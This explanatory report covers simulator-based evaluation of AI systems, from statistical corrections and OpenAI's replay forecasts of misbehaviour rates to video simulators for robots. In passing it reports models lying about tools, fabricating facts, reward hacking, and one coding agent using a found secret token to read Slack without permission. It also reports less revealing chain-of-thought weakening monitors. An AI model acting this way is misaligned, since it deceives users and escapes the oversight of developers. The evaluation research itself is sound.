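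With 50 pairs, the threshold correlation is about 0.14. The example with 20 disagreeing pairs has a correlation of 0.13, so by this rule of thumb the company would still do very slightly better by ignoring its simulator. The loss from using it is tiny compared with the loss from applying the full correction.

The confidence interval is a bigger concern. If an evaluator picks the weight that makes the pairs look most consistent and then calculates the uncertainty from the same pairs, the standard calculation always gives a narrower interval than the real data alone would, even when the estimate has become less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with 20 true labels and found that the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the ordinary intervals did. To fix this, they choose the weight using one half of the pairs, calculate the estimate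 on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This keeps the estimate unbiased but raises the correlation threshold to about 0.21 with 50 pairs.

### How SureSim builds its interval

Badithela and colleagues wanted a confidence interval whose guarantee holds for any number of trials. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, relies on an approximation that can fail when trials are few or nearly all succeed. Their method, SureSim, instead uses a procedure from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that requires only that the scores have a known minimum and maximum.

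In this procedure, the evaluator tests each possible value of the mean by imagining a gambler who bets against it. To test a mean score of 0.8, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each result in turn, using earlier results to decide how much to stake. If the true mean is 0.8, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching ten dollars is at most one in ten. So if the gambler reaches ten dollars, the evaluator rules out 0.8. The remaining values form a 90% confidence interval.

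To apply this to a mixture of real and simulated results, SureSim turns each scene into a number. For most scenes, the number is the simulated score. If a scene also has a real trial, SureSim adds the difference between the two scores (real minus simulated), multiplied by (n + N) / n to make up for the scenes without a real trial. With n = 50 pairs and N = 1,000 further simulations, the multiplier is 21. The SureSim estimate is the average of these numbers, and the gambler bets on them one by one.

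Another version calculates one interval for the rectifier and another for the simulated mean, then adds them. The combined interval is wider unless the number of simulations is very large. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for diagnosing robot manipulation, uses this version.

Badithela and colleagues compared SureSim with control variates, using a second simulator in place of reality so they could check the intervals against a nearly exact mean. The control-variate intervals could be narrower, but they tended to contain the true mean less often as the number of simulations grew. An evaluator who wants the most accurate single number may still prefer a weighted estimate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) found that with 30 pairs and 20 further simulations, SureSim's estimate was less accurate than a plain average of the real trials. The paper suggests that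 the samples may have been too small for SureSim, and notes that the method's main strength is its guaranteed intervals.

### SureSim on real robots

The experiments used a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. Badithela and colleagues collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the further simulations, they used a library of more than 2,100 virtual objects. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between.

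They tested two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise. It had learned one task, putting a tomato on a plate, from 200 demonstrations, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box.

A single robot run is noisy, so for the diffusion policy the researchers paired the average real score over five starting positions with the average simulated score over 100 runs from nearby positions. They also used the same random seed in both to make the scores more comparable. They then repeatedly drew 60 pairs from their data, computed 90% intervals, and calculated how many real trials would have been needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation.

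| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Further simulations | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Mean real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Mean simulated score on the pairs | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of (real − simulated) | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
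| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

In the last column, the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help. Its average was only 0.051 too low, slightly better than the 0.058 for the diffusion policy, but π0 succeeded almost every time from these three positions and the simulator could not predict the few failures. Adding the harder fourth position made the simulator useful again, because it could partly predict the resulting differences between cases. So even with the same policy, a simulator can be worth running for one set of test cases and not for another.

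In the π0 test with four positions, SureSim gained little more after about 500 additional simulations. The saving of 20% to 25% doesn't count the work of building the simulator and the 3D models, so it matters most to a company that already has them or will reuse them for many tests.

The guarantee also requires the further simulations to use objects from the same population as the pairs, but in the experiments those objects came from a separate library. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects with no real counterpart, but π0's simulated score in the four-position test still differed, at 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The difference may be chance, or the library objects may be harder to handle. If they are harder, the estimate of about 0.78 is too low for the real objects, and the interval does not allow for that error.

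### Quantile curves of simulator error

SureSim estimates one average and does not show how wrong the simulator could be in a particular situation. The survey method of Lin and colleagues does, using a curve of the error across situations, which they call scenarios. For each scenario, the method takes a confidence set, a range that probably contains the true value, and records the largest distance between the simulator's result and any value in that range. The curve gives the quantiles of these largest distances. For example, 90% of them are at or below the 0.9 quantile.

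Suppose people's answers to one question, on a scale from −1 to 1, average 0.2, with a confidence set from 0.1 to 0.3, and the simulated answers average 0.5. If we measure discrepancy by the squared difference, the two averages give (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, but the largest discrepancy consistent with the confidence set is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. The method records 0.16. Having less human data generally widens the confidence set, which makes the simulator look worse.

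Some confidence sets will miss the true value, and the method compensates by reading the curve at a slightly higher quantile. Let V(t) be the t-quantile of the recorded discrepancies, and g the average confidence level of the sets. For a new scenario with true discrepancy Δ, and for every level τ between 0 and 1, Lin and colleagues prove that:

Pr[ Δ ≤ V(g × τ + 1 − g) ] ≥ τ − ε

The share of new scenarios with an error below the value on the curve will be at least τ minus a margin ε, which shrinks as the number of scenarios grows. If the sets have an average confidence level of 87% and the evaluator wants a bound for 90% of new scenarios, the evaluator should read the curve at the 0.913 quantile. The guarantee can fail if the original scenarios were unrepresentative by chance, and the evaluator chooses the acceptable probability of that, δ.

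The margin ε is large for realistic datasets. With 235 scenarios and δ = 5%, it is about 0.43, so a nominal 90% guarantee covers only 47% of new scenarios. A sharper version of the theorem reduces the margin to about 0.105 but requires reading the curve at a still higher quantile.

The proof assumes that all the scenarios, including the new one, are independent random draws from one population. The real and simulated samples must be independent of each other. The simulator must stay fixed, and a new prompt counts as a new simulator. The discrepancy measure can be almost any continuous function that equals zero when the two values match.

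Each scenario also needs more than one real observation. Suppose we ask many yes-or-no questions, each to a single person, and half the answers are "yes". Opinion might be evenly split on every question, or it might be unanimously "yes" on some questions and unanimously "no" on the others. The data would look the same in both cases, but a simulator that always predicts an even split would be perfect in the first and badly wrong in the second. SureSim can work with one real trial per scene because it estimates only an average.

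Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 235B on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, comparing 200 simulated answers to each question with the answers of up to 500 people. GPT-4o was the most consistently accurate, with GPT-5 mini close behind, while Llama and Qwen had much larger errors on their worst questions. Every model beat random answers on more than 80% of the questions but failed badly on some. A simple baseline that predicts the answers to a question from human answers to similar questions also did well on most questions, so old human data may already contain much of what an elaborate simulator predicts.

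The survey has more than 90,000 respondents, so Lin and colleagues could check their curves against discrepancies measured almost exactly. The curve for GPT-4o greatly overstated the error with 50 respondents per question, but was much closer with 500 or more.

A company could use the same method for its customer-service agent. Each scenario would be a type of dispute, and the company would need several real conversations of each type. It could then use simulated conversations alone to estimate a range for the real misbehaviour rate in a new type of dispute, as long as the new type came from the same population as the old ones.

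### When real trials are unavailable or dangerous

Developers often want a simulator because they cannot run real trials. Testing a self-driving car around real pedestrians could injure them, and an unreleased chatbot has no users. No statistical correction removes this difficulty, but there are several ways to reduce it.

When only a small part of the population is too dangerous to test, the evaluator can run random trials on the rest and calculate the overall rate twice, first assuming the best about the untested part and then the worst. If the robot in the worked example has a success rate of 58% in the 95% of scenes that are safe to test, its overall rate must be between 55% and 60%, before allowing for sampling error. This works less well for rare misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 0.29% of the cases that the company can test, and 5% of cases are too dangerous to test, the overall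 rate could be anywhere from 0.28% to 5.28%.

When trials are slow rather than dangerous, evaluators can choose them more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a model to decide which combination of camera angle, table height and object position to try next, with a limit of 100 real trials. Trials chosen this way are not a simple random sample, so the evaluator cannot put the results directly into SureSim's formula.

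Data from older systems and other places can also help. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict real results from whatever related data a developer has, even when none of the data are paired. They then correct its predictions with real trials, as in prediction-powered inference. In one test, using evaluations from the United States to help estimate a driving policy's error in Germany reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%. In another, using results from five earlier versions of a policy to evaluate the sixth reduced the variance by 38%, though a detailed simulation stood in for real driving. These data only improve the predictions, so the correction still requires some real results from the new system in the place where it will operate.

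For agents that talk to people, a company can recruit testers before release. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they gave people the same customer-service tasks as their simulated users, and an evaluator could pair the real and simulated results for each task. The corrected estimate would then describe how the agent behaves with recruited testers, who may act differently from customers with their own money at stake. A small number of real trials is also likely to miss rare failures, which therefore need other methods. If the true misbehaviour rate is 0.29%, there is an 86% chance that 50 real trials will contain no misbehaviour.

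A limited release provides the most direct evidence. A company can give the system to a small random group of users under close supervision, measure the simulator's error there, and update the estimate before a wider release. This exposes some real people to the risk, so it suits failures that the company can detect and fix quickly. Before any release, a chatbot developer also has a large number of real conversations between users and its previous model.

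## The case for replaying real conversations with a new model

Deployment Simulation replays a chatbot's past conversations with a new model, so testers don't have to invent the users' requests or guess how common each kind is. If 10% of the customer-service company's past cases involved a conflict, about 10% of a random sample of them will too, even if nobody at the company has thought of conflicts as a category.

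OpenAI's older tests show why the sample matters. Its Challenging Prompts are difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model, warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 21% of these tests, more than 300 times the rate of 0.063% that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT replies. For hateful content, the test rate was about 150 times the ChatGPT rate, so no single factor converts the test scores into real rates.

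In December 2025, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll of OpenAI published a blog post on "production evaluations", an earlier version of the replay method. OpenAI says its earlier research could predict whether a misbehaviour was about to become much more common. Deployment Simulation followed in June 2026, with the harder goal of forecasting how often misbehaviours would occur.

### The five steps

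Williams and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Sample conversations. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. Let the new model answer, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Audit for new misbehaviour. Run an automated search through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
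4. Freeze the estimates. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and record the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. Compare after release. Run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecasts came.

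The last step lets outsiders hold a developer accountable for its numbers. A score on Challenging Prompts can't turn out to be wrong in this way because it isn't a prediction of how often anything will happen.

The forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic in the sample. The study used ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests from software that calls the model directly.

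### How well the forecasts did

The main study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, from August 2025 to March 2026. The first set of conversations came from GPT-5, and the forecasts are for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to work in the background. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded only the last reply in each conversation.

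The simplest prediction a developer might want is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. In the nine harmful-content categories that also have Challenging Prompts scores, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where the test recorded no failures for any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was correct in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

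In the other 14 cases, the real rate changed by less, and Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 8, about as many as guessing would. Challenging Prompts got 9 right. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't tell which forecasts to trust. A large forecast change suggests that the real change may be large too, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that a method's occasional large errors leave some doubt about whether a predicted increase is real.

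The forecasts differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

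| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

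The method best predicted how often the model would lie about tools. The rate tripled, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. For fabricated facts, OpenAI would have been much more accurate had it assumed no change in the rate.

### The test against "no change"

The researchers had registered a hypothesis about this in advance, namely that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than GPT-5.2's old rates. If a forecast gives the probability p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, its score is:

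score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the real outcome less surprising. For each category, the researchers subtracted the old rate's score from the forecast's score, then averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so they calculated the average for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour Deployment Simulation at least as much as the real result.

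The p-value was 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage. Deployment Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. A few common misbehaviours determine this average, because the score penalises the same proportional error more when the rate is high. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss.

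Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that their replay has a steady bias, which matters most in those categories. Their forecast was closer to the real rate than a "no change" forecast, which reuses the old rate, in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favors the method somewhat, because it sorts the categories by how badly the "no change" forecast did. Still, a warning that a rate will triple is more useful to a developer than a precise forecast of a rate that will stay the same.

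They also tested their forecasts against estimates from Challenging Prompts. To get these estimates, they took the three earlier models, fitted a line between test scores and real rates in each category, and read off a rate for GPT-5.4. The results of both tests depend on which version of the forecasts and baselines we use:

| Version | Against GPT-5.2's old rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
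| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

In April the team made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts the day before looking at the real rates. They then found two mistakes. One was a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and fixing it improved those estimates. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like worse forecasts than they were.

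Both corrections counted against the team's own method, which speaks for their honesty. But the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, and they say the final result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The only forecasts made before the release did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

### Calculator hacking

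The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The real rate was also about three times GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, whereas the forecast had implied a fall of about 85%.

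Yet calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding new misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment (behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend) that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during this period. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on conversations replayed with GPT-5.1, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. The old conversations only had to contain requests that would trigger the behaviour in the new model, not examples of it.

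An audit can succeed if a few clear cases turn up among many thousands of replies. A forecast also needs them to turn up as often as they would in real use, so a replay can be good enough for an audit but useless for a forecast. The evidence for the audit is also thin, since it consists of one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, so they could not use that release to test whether the replay would have caught a new behaviour.

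### Separating the sources of error

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could also replay it in its own conversations. This let them make three comparisons:

- Environment error is the difference between GPT-5.4's real rate and its rate when they replayed it in its own conversations. The model and the conversations are the same, so the difference comes from the replay environment.
- Conversation error is the difference between replaying GPT-5.4 in its own conversations and replaying it in GPT-5.2's. Here the model and the environment are the same, and only the conversations differ.
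- Full error is the difference between GPT-5.4's real rate and its rate when they replayed it in GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast that OpenAI would have had before release.

In the formula from the first section, environment error corresponds to the sum of discrepancies, and conversation error to the sum for the wrong mix of situations. The study expresses both as ratios, which multiply to give the total error. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, and replay gives 20 in the model's own conversations and 30 in the older ones. The environment has halved the rate and the older conversations have raised it by half, so the forecast is 25% too low (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

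For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to such differences, because the model can only misuse the browser tool at its normal rate if the tool is available and works normally.

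Errors of this kind are easier to fix than changes in what users ask, and a developer can look for them before release by replaying the current model in its own conversations. If the result differs from the current model's real rate, something is wrong with the environment. The developer could then correct the new model's forecast by the ratio of the real rate to the replayed rate, but this only works if the environment affects both models equally. For harassment, the replay gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast in the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But for help with non-violent wrongdoing, the same method would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the real rate of 11.4.

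### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are much harder to replay than chatbots. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other systems. Restoring all of those systems to their past state is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

The researchers instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories, or records of an agent's messages and actions, from OpenAI employees who used its coding agent, Codex. The original agent was GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

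- The original trajectory. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
- The code as it was at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return the real results, as long as they need nothing from outside.
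- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a call would probably have returned without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator, also GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a trajectory and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the gains added up. The researchers had also improved the simulator's and discriminator's instructions in turn over eight rounds, so the discriminator was not easy to fool.

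This result is strong evidence that the simulated transcripts look real, but weak evidence of how often the agent misbehaves. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in 0.1% of real tasks and never in the simulation, and the transcripts are otherwise identical. Even a perfect discriminator could tell them apart only in the one pair in 1,000 where the real ending contains the harm. It would have to guess in the rest, so it would mistake the simulation for the real transcript in 49.95% of all pairs. Reliably distinguishing that rate from 50% would take about four million pairs, even though the simulator had missed every harmful act.

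The discriminator here was also far from perfect, since it was the same model as the tool simulator and may have missed the simulator's typical mistakes. But even if a discriminator can spot a simulation, the rates may still be right, because it may have noticed a formatting detail that doesn't affect the agent.

Directly comparing the same model's misbehaviour rates in simulated and real settings is more informative. The researchers did this for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI describes the two rates as matching "just about, within error bars". That supports the tool simulator for common misbehaviours. For rare ones, the error bars are wide relative to the rate, so a simulator could be off by a factor of two without anyone noticing.

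### Use in system cards

OpenAI had begun publishing forecasts of this kind before the study came out. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies in ChatGPT might violate the harassment policy. This estimate leaves out the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower, and anyone who checks the forecast later has to count the model's replies before those safeguards act. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

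The card also reports a replay of internal coding work, with misbehaviour graded from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reached this level in 0.01% of cases. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often overall, nearly always in minor ways. OpenAI sorted the flagged cases into recurring patterns, which let it trace much of the increase to specific habits, such as making changes when the user had only asked a question.

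OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a larger comparison. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. If we treat the flags as independent, the reduction is between about 30% and 70% after allowing for sampling error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Minor flags also fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but Astra searched for credentials more often. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

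The simulation was less convincing this time. The discriminator picked the simulated trajectory as the real one in 42.6% of pairs, though this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 49.5% because the discriminator was a newer model. Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often than the original traffic did. But comparing two models on the same tasks is less demanding than forecasting a rate, because an error that changes both rates in the same proportion leaves their ratio correct. OpenAI presents the result as an additional signal about risks inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks are different.

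### One reply at a time

Each replay stops after one reply from the new model, so all the earlier replies come from the old one. In real use, a new model that flatters people slightly more in every reply could steer a long conversation in a direction the old model would not have taken it. Users might also start writing to the new model differently.

The error decomposition gives some idea of how much this mattered for GPT-5.4. Its real conversations contain its own earlier replies and its users' reactions to them, so any effect these have on the next reply is part of the conversation error, which was at most a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The models were similar and people used them in similar ways, so a model with very different abilities could produce a larger error.

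The limit is less severe for coding agents, because one turn can include many actions. For long conversations about mental health or emotional reliance, OpenAI runs separate tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. OpenAI makes these tests deliberately difficult, so they show how a conversation can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Dependence on the grader

The forecasts and the later check use the same grader, so they can agree perfectly even if the grader misses half of all deceptive replies. Replay can also cause grading errors. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from old conversations leads the grader to wrongly flag replies as containing fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than for another.

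OpenAI tested the monitor that grades its coding agents by running it on real transcripts that people had already labelled for severity. On 21 transcripts labelled severity 3, the monitor agreed 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a rating of 3 or higher only 69% of the time. To simulate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss a serious new problem that the monitor had flagged at 2.

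For most kinds of deception, the grader also needs the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. For example, the grader counts a claim as a fabricated fact only if the chain of thought indicates that the model doesn't believe it. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the grader will find fewer fabricated facts even if the model invents just as many. The check after release would not reveal this, because the forecast and the measured rate would both be too low.

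OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, and the Codex comparison relied on the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 may therefore come from less revealing reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its next model is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Highly destructive actions are usually visible without the chain of thought, so forecasts of deleted data should be more reliable than forecasts of deception.

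## The case for using simulators only to rank systems and find faults

Developers can choose the better of two versions of a robot policy, or find and fix a policy's faults, without knowing how often the policy succeeds in real use. A simulator can help with both tasks even if its success rates are far from the real ones. On this view, developers should use simulators for those two tasks and estimate absolute success rates by other means.

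### Running a robot policy inside generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, each simulated run starts with real images from the robot's four cameras and an instruction, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag. The policy uses the images to choose about a second of movement. The video model generates what the four cameras would show if the robot moved that way, and the policy chooses its next movements from those images. The run ends after eight seconds, and a person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

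Errors in the generated video can make a run fail even when the policy did nothing wrong. Veo has trouble simulating small objects that the robot touches, and sometimes an object appears from nowhere. If these errors turn about the same share of every policy's successes into failures, all the success rates will be too low, but the best policy will still rank first.

### Two measures of ranking agreement

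Researchers usually check a simulator's ranking with two numbers. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated rate, and let R̄ and S̄ be the averages over all n policies. The Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 if the two rates have no linear relationship.

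The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) looks only at the order. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. For each policy we take the largest violation it is involved in, then average over the policies:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ { |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0 }

The table shows both measures for two invented simulators.

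| | Real success rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 30% | 52% |
| Policy 3 | 50% | 25% | 57% |
| Policy 4 | 20% | 10% | 22% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1 | 0.97 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average error | | 26 points | 5 points |

Simulator A gives half the real success rate for every policy, yet it gets a perfect score on both measures. Simulator B is much closer to the real rates but ranks policies 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Neither measure penalises a simulator for being consistently too low or too high, so a reader told only that "r = 0.99" can't tell whether a simulated 40% means 40% or 80% in reality.

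Halving the rates makes even ranking harder, because it also halves the gaps between policies. Telling a 60% policy from a 50% one takes roughly three times as many runs if the simulator shows them as 30% and 25%. This usually doesn't matter much, because extra simulated runs are easy to do.

### What the comparisons found

The Veo simulator ranked eight policies correctly, but its success rates were too low. The policies were tested on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in reality and in the simulator. The simulated and real success rates had a strong linear relationship.

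The team then changed the scenes with an image editor and built real scenes to match. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, a new background less, and distracting toys least. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates. The simulator also compared five policies well when the background changed or toys appeared. Comparing them was harder with unfamiliar objects because every policy did badly.

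*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared its video simulator with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real robot trials. Each simulated run started from the opening images of a real trial and lasted 30 seconds, and GPT-4o scored the robot's progress from 0 to 5. Across 4,186 runs with eight policies, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard scores. The two scores use different scales, so the comparison tests ranking and not success rates.

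The result depends partly on the grading. The 0-to-5 scale gives a policy credit for progress it made before the video broke down. Counting only complete successes lowered the correlation to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.944 on the scale and 0.876 for complete successes.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to place the robot in settings such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility, and the correlation with the leaderboard was still 0.970. But the leaderboard trials took place in ordinary rooms, so the result shows only that the simulated ranking barely changed with the setting. Nobody has checked whether the real ranking would be the same in a nuclear facility.

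Video simulators differ widely in how well they rank policies. *BWM* (2026), which introduces a new video simulator, reports results for six simulators on the WorldArena benchmark, which uses five versions of one robot policy, trained on between 10% and 100% of the available data. Correlations with results from RoboTwin, a physics simulator, ranged from 0.483 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5 to 0.986 for Ctrl-World. Because the reference was itself a simulator, a perfect correlation would show only that two simulators agree.

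*BWM* also reports a test of one policy on six real-robot tasks. The policy succeeded in 51% of real trials, while the simulators predicted between 59% and 93%. Ctrl-World was the best at ranking policies on WorldArena, but its predicted success rates had a correlation of only about 0.19 with the real ones across the six tasks. It predicted 80% success at pushing a ball into a box, and the real figure was 32%. A simulator that can rank policies may therefore be poor at predicting which tasks are hard for a policy.

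These errors were in the opposite direction to Veo's, so developers can't assume that a video simulator gives cautious estimates. One likely cause is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which train a video model to show success. The version of the BWM simulator that included failed attempts predicted 59% overall, while the version without them predicted 87%.

Simulated success rates can be close to real ones. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, trained a video model with deliberately disturbed robot movements to make its simulated failures more realistic. For six policies, each with 90 real trials, its predicted success rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.983. The MMRV was 0.002 rather than zero because the simulator predicted a tie between two policies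 that were one success apart in the real trials. However, the model received the full sequence of movements for each trial in advance, so the policies never had to react to the generated images. This avoids much of the build-up of errors, but developers don't have these movements for a policy they haven't yet run on a real robot.

Physics simulators show a similar spread. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) built virtual scenes automatically from videos of real ones. Across five types of policy and seven tasks, its simulated results had an average correlation of 0.911 with real results and an MMRV of 0.018. An earlier system's correlation was more than 0.59 lower.

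A simulator's appearance is an unreliable guide to how well it ranks systems. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic video-quality scores with human judgements of whether simulated runs matched real ones. Some scores were useful, but a score for background stability correlated at −0.45 with the human judgements. A video can have a very stable background because nothing in it moves, which makes it useless for testing a robot.

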